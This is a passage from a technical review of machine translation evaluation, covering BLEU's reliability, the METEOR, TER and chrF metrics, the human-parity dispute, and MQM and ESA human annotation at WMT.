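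English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced the top-ranked entry by choosing among the machine's suggested phrases and editing the result. The other six entries came from fully automatic statistical systems, most of them tuned to BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues measured the agreement between BLEU and human ratings with R², the square of the correlation. For adequacy, R² was 0.87 among the six automatic systems but 0.14 with the edited entry included. For fluency, it fell from 0.74 to 0.002.

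One partly human entry might be a special case, so they ran a second test with Systran, a commercial system based on hand-written linguistic rules. They trained two statistical systems on French and English proceedings of the European Parliament, one on all the data and the other on a sixty-fourth of it. The second was deliberately poor, with a BLEU score only just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. The test sentences came from the same proceedings, so the statistical systems had probably learned Parliament's habitual phrases, which would also appear in the references.

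Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore suggested revisiting methods that researchers had dropped for not raising BLEU scores, such as programs that work out which sense of an ambiguous word is meant.

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) gathered 284 published correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers. He rated them on a scale adapted from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure something convenient, such as the amount of virus in a patient's blood, instead of the outcome they care about, such as how long the patient lives. A correlation of at least 0.85 counted as high and one between 0.70 and 0.85 as medium. Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high, but those for individual texts were poor, as were those for programs that generate text from data instead of translating.

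BLEU's correlation with human judgments varied widely even on similar tasks. For English-to-German news translation at WMT, it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013, 0.22 in 2014 and 0.78 in 2016. Some of this variation probably comes from differences in the competing systems and changes in how WMT collected human rankings and calculated correlations. But a researcher with new systems and a new test set faces the same variation, and cannot predict from these figures whether BLEU will work.

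Reiter also objected that nearly all of these studies compared BLEU with ratings given in artificial conditions. Only one compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the text, and all its correlations were low or negative. He concluded that developers can use BLEU to weed out bad ideas quickly, but that it should not be the main evidence in a scientific paper. He could not tell whether BLEU is biased towards certain technologies, because many papers did not state how the systems they compared worked.

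### One name for many scores

BLEU scores also depend on settings that papers often leave out. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same English-to-Finnish translations at 22.0 with one reference and 25.3 with two. Some well-known Arabic and Chinese test sets had four references, which made systems seem unusually good at translating these languages.

A more common problem is tokenisation, which means splitting a text into the units that BLEU counts as words. Tokenisation schemes can treat "rich-text" as one word or two, and can separate a full stop from the word before it or leave it attached. These choices change the n-grams in the reference and therefore the score. Post applied three common schemes to one system's output for each of 12 translation directions. The highest and lowest scores differed by about one point on average, and by 1.8 points for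 German into English. Many papers reported gains smaller than that for a new method.

The score also depends on whether capitalization counts. If it does, Translation B's "On" no longer matches the reference's "on", and its second "the" cannot match "The", so B has three matching words instead of five. Some systems of the time replaced rare words with a placeholder, and researchers could raise their scores by accident if they did the same to the reference, because the placeholders would then match each other. In Post's test, this raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4.

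Post tried to work out which settings seven influential papers had used and could not be sure for four of them. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Test set names could also be ambiguous. The 2014 English-to-German set from WMT, for example, existed in versions of 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

His remedy was sacreBLEU, a free program that downloads standard test sets and applies the same tokenisation to the references and the system's output. Researchers give it untokenised text and never handle the references themselves. It prints a short line with each score, and two scores are comparable if their lines match. The line records the test set, the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the smoothing, the tokenisation and the program's version.

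Many researchers kept using their own tokenisation. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2022) examined systems that produce all the words of a translation at once. It found that differences in how earlier papers had processed their references changed scores by up to 1.7 points.

### Relying on BLEU alone

Many translation papers in the 2010s relied on BLEU alone. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU scores, and 74.3% reported no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, that second share was 82.1%. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics over the same period, but 89% of them never appeared in a translation paper at the main conferences other than the one that introduced them.

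Marie and colleagues showed how BLEU can lead to the wrong conclusion. In WMT's 2020 Japanese-to-English task, a system from the company NiuTrans beat one from Tohoku University by 1.1 BLEU points, a lead that most papers would have presented as a clear improvement. But the Tohoku system scored very slightly higher on chrF, which matches characters instead of words, and human judges ranked it first.

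The size of a difference in BLEU can also mislead. When Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence of the Tohoku output with a single word repeated 10,000 times, BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because it pools word counts across the whole test set. A statistical test correctly found no significant difference, since nearly all the sentences were unchanged. Up to 65% of papers included such a test in 2011, but the share fell sharply after 2016.

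Nearly 40% of papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, often without sacreBLEU. The systems they compared had often been trained on different data, which can affect the score more than the method under test. In one of Marie and colleagues' experiments, leaving long sentences out of the training data lowered a system's BLEU score from 30.9 to 26.6. Of the papers from those two years, 17.4% relied only on BLEU scores, copied some of them, used neither sacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems trained or tested on different data.

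Researchers probably kept using BLEU largely out of habit and to compare their results with older work. Reviewers could also make it hard to drop. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported METEOR, a rival metric, but not BLEU.

BLEU also has advantages. It needs no training data and runs in seconds on an ordinary computer. Anyone can work out by hand why Translation A scored 0.67, which is impossible with a neural network that has hundreds of millions of parameters. With fixed settings, BLEU will give the same score in ten years. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still reports BLEU so that readers can compare its results with two decades of earlier work, and describes it as good at identifying poor translations and detecting large improvements. Lavie and colleagues included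 it as a baseline in WMT's 2025 evaluation task.

Even Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for following broad changes to one system, for comparing systems that work in similar ways, and for tuning weights until a better metric came along. They advised against using it to compare very different kinds of systems or to look for improvements that affect only a few sentences. For example, teaching a system to stop dropping "not" might correct only a handful of sentences in a test set and barely move the score, however much it mattered to readers.

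## METEOR, TER and chrF: repairs to word matching

Most metrics that followed BLEU still compared a translation with a human reference, but changed the parts of the formula that seemed at fault. Translation C, "The committee did not approve the proposal on Monday", helps show what each change achieved. It is correct, but BLEU scores it slightly below Translation A, which leaves out "not".

### NIST: more credit for rare words

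BLEU gives as much credit for matching "the" as for matching "committee". Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, weighted each matching n-gram by how informative it is:

Info(w₁…wₙ) = log₂ (count of w₁…wₙ₋₁ / count of w₁…wₙ)

The counts come from the reference translations. For a single word, the numerator is the total number of words. If one word in 16 is "the", a match on it has a weight of log₂ 16, or 4, while a match on a word that occurs once in 1,024 words has a weight of 10. For longer n-grams, the weight depends on how predictable the last word is from the words before it. "Minister" nearly always follows "prime" in news stories, so matching "prime minister" adds little to the weight already given for matching "prime".

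For each n-gram length from one to five words, the NIST score, named after the institute that built it, divides the total weight of the matches by the number of n-grams in the output. It then adds the five results. Because BLEU multiplies its results instead, a translation with no matching 4-gram scores zero under BLEU but not automatically under NIST. The NIST brevity penalty is also smaller for translations that are slightly too short. Translation A loses about 5% of its score for being one word short, compared with about 10% under BLEU.

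Doddington compared NIST and BLEU on translations into English from Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish. NIST correlated better than BLEU with adequacy ratings for all four languages, but with fluency ratings only for Chinese. Each comparison involved only four to six systems. The weighting itself helped for single words but hurt for sequences of three or more, probably because the references were too small a sample to show how rare a long sequence is.

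### METEOR: recall, stems and synonyms

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, considered BLEU's brevity penalty a poor substitute for recall. They also objected that BLEU never establishes which word in the translation corresponds to which word in the reference. METEOR does this first, in three stages:

1. It pairs identical words.
2. Among the words left over, it pairs those with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers".
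3. It pairs any remaining words that share a meaning in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms.

METEOR matches each word with at most one word in the other text. If a stage allows several equally large sets of matches, METEOR uses the one that changes the word order least. With several references, it scores the translation against each one separately and keeps the best score, so a system gains nothing by combining words from different references.

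METEOR then combines precision (P) and recall (R), with nine times as much weight on recall:

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

Word order enters through a penalty. A chunk is a run of paired words that are next to each other, in the same order, in both texts. The fewer chunks there are, the better the order:

Score = F × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

All nine tokens in Translation A (eight words and the full stop) have matches, so P is 1, and R is 9/10. F is therefore 9 / 9.9, or 0.909. The missing "not" splits the match into two chunks, "The committee did" and "approve the plan on Monday.", so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/9)³, or about 0.005. The final score is 0.90 out of 1, even though the translation states the opposite of the original.

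Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on the output of seven Chinese-to-English and six Arabic-to-English systems. Human judges had scored these translations for adequacy and fluency. The table shows correlations with the average human score.

| Score | Chinese, whole systems | Chinese, single sentences | Arabic, single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.817 | | |
| NIST | 0.892 | | |
| Precision alone | 0.752 | 0.286 | 0.287 |
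| Recall alone | 0.941 | 0.320 | 0.334 |
| F | 0.952 | 0.327 | 0.340 |
| METEOR | 0.964 | 0.331 | 0.347 |

Most of the gain came from recall, the share of reference words that a translation contains in any order. Recall alone beat BLEU and NIST, and the penalty for word order added very little. Looser matching helped somewhat more. With exact matches only, the correlation for single Arabic sentences was 0.312. Stemming raised it to 0.329 and synonyms to 0.347. These values are low, partly because the human scores were noisy. When Banerjee and Lavie used human scores that another team had adjusted for differences between judges, METEOR's correlation rose to 0.403 for Arabic and 0.365 for Chinese.

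They had set the constants in these formulas by hand. Later versions replaced them with parameters tuned to reproduce human rankings. *Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) also gave less weight to very common words and let whole phrases match if a table listed them as paraphrases. A program can build such a table from translated texts. If "plan" and "proposal" are both common translations of the same German word, they are probably paraphrases.

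All this made METEOR hard to extend. The 2011 version covered five languages, with a stemmer for four of them and synonyms only for English. Each language needed its own set of human rankings for tuning, from about 7,000 for Spanish to 45,000 for English. Tuning could also make the metric worse. When Denkowski and Lavie tuned the 2011 version on rankings from 2009 and tested it on those from 2010, it did better than its predecessor for English, French and Spanish but slightly worse for Czech and German.

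METEOR's emphasis on recall also made it risky to use for tuning translation systems. Denkowski and Lavie tuned an Urdu-to-English system to several versions of the metric. The version that best matched human rankings produced a system with much worse BLEU and TER scores than one tuned to BLEU, because a metric that favours recall rewards a system for adding words. They released a separate version for tuning that weights precision and recall equally.

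In *Meteor Universal*, Denkowski and Lavie (2014) tried to remove most of the work of adapting METEOR to a new language. They extracted the paraphrases and the list of common words from the same translated texts that developers use to train translation systems, and they learned a single set of parameters from about 100,000 human rankings in eight language directions. They tested the metric on Russian, which was not among the target languages in those rankings, using Kendall's τ, the number of translation pairs a metric orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total. METEOR's τ was 0.128 and BLEU's was 0.068, which means that METEOR ordered about 56% of the pairs correctly and BLEU about 53%, where guessing would get 50%.

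### TER and HTER: counting corrections

If a correct phrase stands in a different place than in the reference, BLEU loses the n-grams at its edges. A BLEU score also has no everyday meaning. Translation Edit Rate, or TER, addresses both problems. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define it as

TER = smallest number of edits that turns the translation into the reference / number of words in the reference

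An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a block of words. A move counts as one edit, regardless of the block's length or how far it moves. Lower scores are better. Translation A needs one insertion in ten words, so its TER is 0.10.

Without moves, translation B, "On Monday the panel rejected the proposal", is eight edits away from the reference. Moving "On Monday" to the end counts as one edit and leaves five others (three replacements and two insertions), so the total is six and the TER is 0.60. Finding the best combination of moves would be far too slow for long sentences, so the program repeatedly makes the single move that most reduces the number of other edits, and stops when no move helps.

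With several references, TER counts the edits to the nearest one and divides by the references' average length. It still greatly overstates the number of errors. In an example from Snover and colleagues, the reference begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week" and the translation begins "This week the Saudis denied". The translation is fluent and accurate except that it later omits "American" before "New York Times", but matching the 13-word reference takes 4 edits, a TER of 31%.

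They addressed this with human-targeted TER, or HTER. A person corrects the machine's output, changing as little as possible, until it is fluent and means the same as the references. The program then counts the edits between the output and the corrected version. For Translation A, the person would insert "not", so HTER is also 0.10. Translation B needs no correction, so its HTER is 0. Unlike BLEU and TER, HTER ranks B above A, because a person has decided which differences from the reference matter.

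Snover and colleagues tested this on 100 Arabic sentences, each translated into English by two systems. Four English speakers who worked without the Arabic originals made the corrections. The average error rate fell from 49.6% under TER, with four references, to 33.5% under HTER, so about a third of the edits that TER counted were unnecessary. The correlations with the average scores of two human judges, over the 200 translations, were:

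| Metric | One reference | Four references | Corrected output as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.325 | 0.391 | 0.579 |
| TER | 0.390 | 0.539 | 0.630 |
| METEOR | 0.493 | 0.550 | 0.602 |

TER with one reference did as well as BLEU with four. But the choice of reference mattered more than the choice of formula, since every metric did best when the reference was a corrected version of the output itself. TER with this kind of reference, called HTER, agreed with each judge (0.506 and 0.575) better than the judges agreed with each other (0.478). Snover and colleagues concluded that people who evaluate translations should correct them and count the errors instead of giving scores.

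HTER resembles post-editing, in which a translator corrects machine output before publication, and people outside the field can easily understand it as the share of words that need changing. It measures the work of correction less directly. The annotators were coached to keep the number of edits low, and without coaching they would have tended to copy a reference. They took three to seven minutes per sentence, longer than a judge needs to score one. Two translations with the same HTER can also take very different amounts of time to correct, for example, if one has an obvious spelling mistake and the other has a wrong number that somebody must look up.

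A human has to correct every new output, so HTER suits occasional evaluations better than daily development. GALE, a DARPA research programme, adopted it for its official tests in 2006. *Edit Distance* (Przybocki, Sanders and Le, 2006) describes two trials that NIST ran beforehand, partly to see how well different editors agreed.

### chrF: matching characters

BLEU and TER treat two forms of the same word as different words. This matters less in English, where most nouns have only two common forms, but many languages change a word's ending according to its role in the sentence. The Czech for "committee" is "výbor", which becomes "výboru" or "výborem" after certain prepositions and verbs. METEOR can match words by their stems, but this requires a stemmer for each language. Maja Popović's chrF, introduced in 2015, instead compares sequences of one to six characters. "Výborem" contains five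 3-character sequences, and three of them ("výb", "ýbo" and "bor") also occur in "výboru", so a translation with the right word but the wrong ending still gets partial credit.

The program calculates precision and recall for each length from one to six, averages each over the six lengths to get chrP and chrR, and combines them:

chrF = (1 + β²) × chrP × chrR / (β² × chrP + chrR)

β sets how many times more important recall is than precision, and is usually 2. For Translation A, with spaces and capitalization ignored, chrP is 0.927 and chrR is 0.855, so chrF is 5 × 0.927 × 0.855 / (4 × 0.927 + 0.855), or 0.87. The variant chrF++ also counts single words and pairs of words.

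Since chrF doesn't depend on word boundaries, it needs no tokeniser and avoids the inconsistencies that Post found in published BLEU scores. This matters most for languages written without spaces. For WMT's 2025 evaluation task, Lavie and colleagues had to run BLEU with separate tokenisers for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but used the same chrF settings for every language.

Popović (2016), in *CHRF deconstructed*, tested eleven values of β on WMT's translations from 2014 and 2015, along with a version of the formula that matched words instead of characters. With β at 2, matching characters gave an average τ of 0.378 for translation into English, compared with 0.323 for matching words. The advantage of characters was larger for translation out of English, mostly into languages with richer inflection, where the averages were 0.353 and 0.284. Recall also mattered more in that direction. Popović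 also tried weighting some sequence lengths more than others, since single characters were the least informative, but equal weights worked best.

A smaller experiment suggests why characters work better. Popović measured how much scores varied among translations that people had rated equally good. For poor translations, the word and character versions varied by similar amounts. For English-to-Serbian translations with a perfect human rating, the standard deviation was 25.0 points for words and 7.7 for characters. Word matching apparently gave some excellent translations very low scores because they used different word forms or a different word order than the reference. This set had only about 200 sentences, but Doddington had found something similar in 2002. BLEU's correlation with adequacy ratings was 0.95 across six commercial systems but 0.71 across seven professional translators, and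 its correlation with fluency ratings fell from 0.97 to 0.17.

chrF has lasted best of these repairs. Lavie and colleagues included it in their baselines in 2025, but not METEOR or TER, and it was one of the older metrics that led at the segment level. To save human effort, WMT's organisers also used chrF that year to measure how much the systems' translations of each text differed from one another, and had people rate only the half of the texts whose translations varied most.

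### Resemblance to a single reference

The next table shows the three translations' scores on all these metrics, ignoring capitalization. The second METEOR row assumes a synonym list that pairs "panel" with "committee" and "proposal" with "plan". The HTER row assumes an annotator who accepts "proposal".

| Metric | A: "not" is missing | B: "rejected the proposal" | C: "proposal" for "plan" |
|---|---|---|---|
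| BLEU | 0.67 | 0 | 0.66 |
| METEOR, exact matches | 0.904 | 0.38 | 0.895 |
| METEOR, with synonyms | 0.904 | 0.65 | 0.999 |
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| TER (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| HTER (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Without a synonym list or a human corrector, every metric scores the false sentence A at least as high as the correct sentence C. Matching synonyms puts C ahead of A, but B remains far behind A, partly because METEOR's synonym stage pairs single words and so cannot match "rejected" with "did not approve". A paraphrase table could contain that match, but nobody can list every equivalent phrase in advance.

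Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of insensitivity systematically in *DEMETR*. They took 1,000 machine translations into English, checked that their quality was decent, and damaged them in more than 30 ways, one change at a time. A metric passed if it gave the damaged version a worse score than the original. On critical errors, such as a reversed negation, an antonym or a wrong number, chrF passed 91% of the time, METEOR 83%, BLEU 80% and TER 73%.

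A metric can fail this test because the altered word did not match the reference even before the change. In Translation C, replacing "proposal" with "objection" leaves BLEU and TER unchanged, since neither word is in the reference. The test is also lenient because any drop in score counts as a pass, even if a metric lowers Translation A's score only slightly for the missing "not".

The metrics that weight words unequally do so by frequency, so they penalize a missing "not" even less than metrics that weight all words equally. NIST gives little credit for matching "not" because it is one of the most common words in English. Denkowski and Lavie classed a word as a function word if it made up at least 0.1% of the words in a large collection of text, which almost certainly includes "not". In their 2011 settings for English, a function word counted a third as much as a content word, so dropping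 "not" lowered a translation's score less than dropping "Monday".

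## Expert error annotation: MQM and its cheaper successors

Word-matching metrics deduct very little for a missing "not", and crowd workers could overlook such errors too. The problem grew when neural networks replaced statistical systems, because neural output was more fluent and raters usually scored each sentence in isolation. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison across 11 languages in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did and made very few corrections.

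### The human parity dispute

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores of a system's translations and those of human translations on a test set. Bilingual crowd workers saw the Chinese sentence with one translation and rated the translation from 0 to 100 on the Direct Assessment slider. The researchers collected three ratings for each item and excluded raters who failed to notice deliberately damaged translations.

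| Translation | Average score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's highest-scoring system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| New human translation | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| WMT's original human reference | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 |

The top two scores did not differ significantly, although each rested on at least 1,827 ratings. Hassan and colleagues did not extend the claim to other languages or kinds of text, and noted that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors. But the raters might also have been unable to see a real difference. Two other teams tested this possibility with the data Microsoft released.

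Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that raters missed the machine's errors when they judged sentences in isolation. They hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience and paid them about $189 each to judge 55 articles and 120 single sentences. Four translators saw the Chinese source with a human translation and Microsoft's machine translation, and chose the more accurate one. Four others saw only the two translations and chose the one in better English. The table leaves out ties.

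| Choices in favour of the human translation | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Fluency | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

The professionals' preference for the human translation was significant except when they judged single sentences for accuracy. On that task, they could not tell human from machine translation any better than Microsoft's crowd workers had. Some mistakes were visible only in whole articles. In a six-sentence story about an app, the human translator always used the name "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine, which translated each sentence separately, produced "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The experiment was small, and agreement between translators was low, with κ between 0.13 and 0.32.

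Toral and colleagues found that half of the test set's 2,001 sentences had originally been written in English. WMT had paid to have them translated into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so these sentences were probably easier for a machine to translate.

To check the parity claim, two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences, reading them in order with the neighbouring sentences in view. On text originally in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 on TrueSkill and Microsoft's scored 1.20, a significant difference. On text originally in English, Microsoft's system was slightly ahead, but not significantly. Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's own crowd ratings without the sentences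 that came from English, and the human translation was significantly better there too. This result is the most damaging to the parity claim because it doesn't depend on new raters or a different task.

The results also varied with the raters' expertise. The human translation led Microsoft's by 1.05 points among the professionals and by 0.38 among the researchers. Agreement (κ) was 0.25 between the two professionals and 0.13 among the researchers. These figures are rough because there were only five raters. The human translations also had flaws. One began "Take a look of the astounding architecture", and Toral and colleagues suspected that the translators were inexperienced or that the text was carelessly corrected machine output. They recommended using professional raters, whole documents, source texts in their original language and reference translations by experienced translators.

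### Marking errors instead of giving scores

A score of 60, even from a professional, doesn't show what was wrong with a translation. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires the rater to mark each error. Arle Lommel and colleagues described it in 2014 as part of EU-funded research on translation quality. MQM is more a framework than a single metric, since users choose the errors relevant to their texts from a standard vocabulary. Its guidelines give suggested weights of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors, and an estimated cost of about $1 per segment for three annotators.

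The version now common in research comes from a Google team, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), who set it out in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. The annotator reads the whole document, highlights each error and chooses a category. The main ones are:

- accuracy, such as a mistranslation, an omission or an addition;
- fluency, such as faulty grammar, spelling or punctuation;
- terminology that is inconsistent or wrong for the context;
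- awkward style;
- local conventions, such as the format of dates, names and currencies.

The annotator then chooses a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but does no such harm. "Neutral" is for matters of taste. Each severity has a weight:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Whole segment too garbled to analyse | 25 |

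A segment's score is the sum of these weights, averaged over its annotators, and 0 is perfect. Annotators mark at most five errors, so the worst possible score is 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. They dropped the critical level because what counts as critical depends on how the text will be used.

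For Translation A, "The committee did approve the plan on Monday", an annotator would highlight "nicht" in the German source and mark a major omission, giving a score of 5. Translation B, "On Monday the panel rejected the proposal", has no errors and scores 0. If one of three annotators marked a minor mistranslation because "rejected" is slightly too strong, B's average would be 0.33. Either way, B scores far better than A, a gap that none of the word-matching metrics showed without a human corrector.

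The weights are still crude. Five clumsy phrases add up to 5, the same as one major error, and without a critical level, a mistranslation that reverses a committee's decision is penalized no more than any other major error.

### What the experts changed

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to the output of WMT's 2020 evaluation, covering 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. They used ten sets of translations for each language pair, including three human translations into German and two into English. Six professional translators annotated each language pair, with three marking each segment. For comparison, they also had other professionals and crowd workers rate the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

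The table shows the rankings for English into German. The third human version is a deliberately free paraphrase of an existing translation.

| Translation | WMT's official rank | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | MQM rank and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (0.75) |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 (0.91) |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 (1.41) |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 (2.02) |
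| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 (2.25) |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 (2.33) |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 (2.35) |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 (2.45) |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 (2.48) |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 (2.99) |

WMT's raters had ranked the paraphrase last, but the MQM annotators ranked it above every machine translation, probably because they could mark a translation down only for errors, not for unusual wording.

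The reversal was even greater from Chinese into English. WMT had ranked the human translation last of nine, but under MQM the two human translations scored 3.43 and 3.62, while the best machine system scored 5.03. WMT's ranking of the systems correlated negatively with the MQM ranking. Some of the disagreement may be due to the task, since WMT's crowd workers for this language pair compared each translation with another human translation instead of the Chinese source.

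Much of the improvement came from using professional raters rather than from marking errors. Professionals using the simple 0 to 6 scale also ranked every human translation above the machine systems, and they put the systems in much the same order as MQM, whereas crowd workers using the same scale did not. For single segments, however, the professionals' scores and MQM agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues considered the simple scale good enough for WMT's rankings, and MQM necessary for telling similar systems apart.

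MQM also shows what kinds of mistakes a system makes. Mistranslation was the largest category, and the machines lost 4.3 times as many points to it as the human translators did from English into German. The human translators lost more points than the machines for additions, perhaps because they added words to make the text read better.

The MQM ratings also cast doubt on earlier tests of metrics. When Freitag and colleagues compared the automatic metrics from WMT's 2020 task with the MQM ranking, nearly all of them matched it better than WMT's human ratings did, including simple ones such as chrF, which reached a τ of 0.8 for English into German. But that comparison covered only seven machine systems. Adding the human translations, which were better than all of the machine output, cut the metrics' average τ from 0.64 to 0.12 for English into German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese into English,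 because the metrics were poor at ranking the human translations higher.

Even trained annotators differed in strictness. The harshest of the six English-into-German raters gave error scores 23% above the group's average, and the mildest 15% below it. For Chinese into English, the range was 26% above to 29% below. To reproduce the full ranking with a τ of 0.9, an evaluation would need an estimated 951 ratings per system for English into German and 3,720 for Chinese into English. At the guidelines' price of about a third of a dollar per rating, this comes to roughly $320 and $1,240 per system. The same budget gives a more reliable ranking if raters mark three consecutive sentences from each of many documents, and if they rate every system's translations of the same documents.

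### Error Span Annotation

In 2021, WMT adopted MQM as its standard for testing metrics. Its main translation task, which covers many more languages, kept using sliders and added labels for the quality levels in 2022. Trained MQM annotators can cost twice as much as ordinary translators, and some languages have none. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Error Span Annotation* that annotating a segment with MQM costs up to ten times as much as rating it with a slider.

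Their alternative, ESA, drops the error categories. An annotator highlights each error, marks it as minor or major, and uses a special tag for missing text. With all the errors marked, the annotator then scores the segment from 0 to 100. In Translation A, the annotator would mark the missing "not" as a major error and decide how much it should lower the score.

The final score avoids two weaknesses of adding up errors. A long paragraph gets more penalties than a short one of the same quality, and one mistake can affect several words. For example, a system translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data. The auxiliary verb was wrong as well, so the annotator marked two words but still gave the sentence 70.

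Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 English-to-German translations, one of them by a human, of the same 207 segments. Ten experienced annotators used MQM, while eight bilingual speakers and then ten translators used ESA. WMT's existing MQM annotations of these texts served as the standard.

| | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per paragraph | 49 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in WMT's annotations | 95% | 95% |
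| Correlation between two groups' scores | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between an annotator's scores two months apart | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Damaged copy scored below the original | 78% | 86% |
| Inserted error marked | 76% | 56% |

The MQM annotators also earned twice as much per hour, so an ESA paragraph cost about a third as much.

Kocmi and colleagues concluded that ESA annotators were more consistent throughout, but their results only partly support this. When they compared the order of scores instead of their size, MQM annotators matched their own earlier work better (a τ of 0.21, against 0.15 for ESA). The comparison between groups is also uneven, because the second set of MQM annotations was WMT's own, made with different software. It contained 3.37 errors per segment, while the new annotators had marked 0.53. The two ESA groups differed too, with 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment. The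 number of errors marked appears to depend more on the annotators than on the method.

Annotators' error marks are even less repeatable than their scores. When MQM annotators annotated the same texts again after two months, only 29% of the errors they marked overlapped with ones they had marked before, and only 8% also had the same severity and detailed category. ESA annotators often lowered the score of a damaged translation without highlighting the damage. An ESA score is therefore better evidence of quality than the highlighted words.

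In *AI-assisted ESA*, the annotator starts from errors that a quality-estimation program has already marked, and can accept, change or delete them. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan report that this cut the time per segment only from 58 to 52 seconds. The final annotations contained 1.6 errors per segment instead of 0.5, however, so the time per error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. Annotators rarely marked errors in segments where the program had found none, and skipping those segments would have saved up to 24% of the budget with almost the same results.

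Annotators agreed more with each other when they had this help. That could be because the program drew their attention to real errors, or because they all accepted the same suggestions. In the second case, a metric that resembled the program would look better than it was when tested against their annotations.

### From ESA to contrastive ESA at WMT

WMT switched its main task to ESA in 2024. Professional translators annotated nearly 50,000 translations, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025).

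The 2025 evaluation was larger, with 60 systems and 30 language pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that humans evaluated half of the pairs, using ESA for all but two of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 won most often, according to co-author Dranch's (2025) summary in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*.

Contrastive ESA shows the annotator several translations of a document side by side, but the annotator still marks errors and scores each translation separately. Someone who saw only Translation A might miss the dropped "not". Seeing Translation B next to it makes the error easier to notice, because the committee approves the plan in one translation and rejects it in the other. The annotator also reads the source once instead of several times.

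Zouhar and colleagues also changed the score, which moves in steps of 5 and has a description for each range. A score of 85 or more means the text needs little or no proofreading, while 20 or less means it needs a new translation. In a small trial with one translation on screen, the new instructions reduced the average gap between two annotators' scores from 15.9 to 13.4 points, though annotators took 167 seconds per segment instead of 151.

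In the main experiment, professional translators rated nine machine translations and one human translation of 97 English segments into Japanese, seeing one to four translations on screen at a time.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Gap between two annotators | Gap when one annotator rated twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
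| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at once, which saved 31% of the time and brought their scores closest together. The remaining gap of 17 points between annotators is still large, because the average scores of neighbouring systems often differ by only one or two points, so ranking systems takes many segments. Annotators also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, so some of the time saved may have come from being less thorough.

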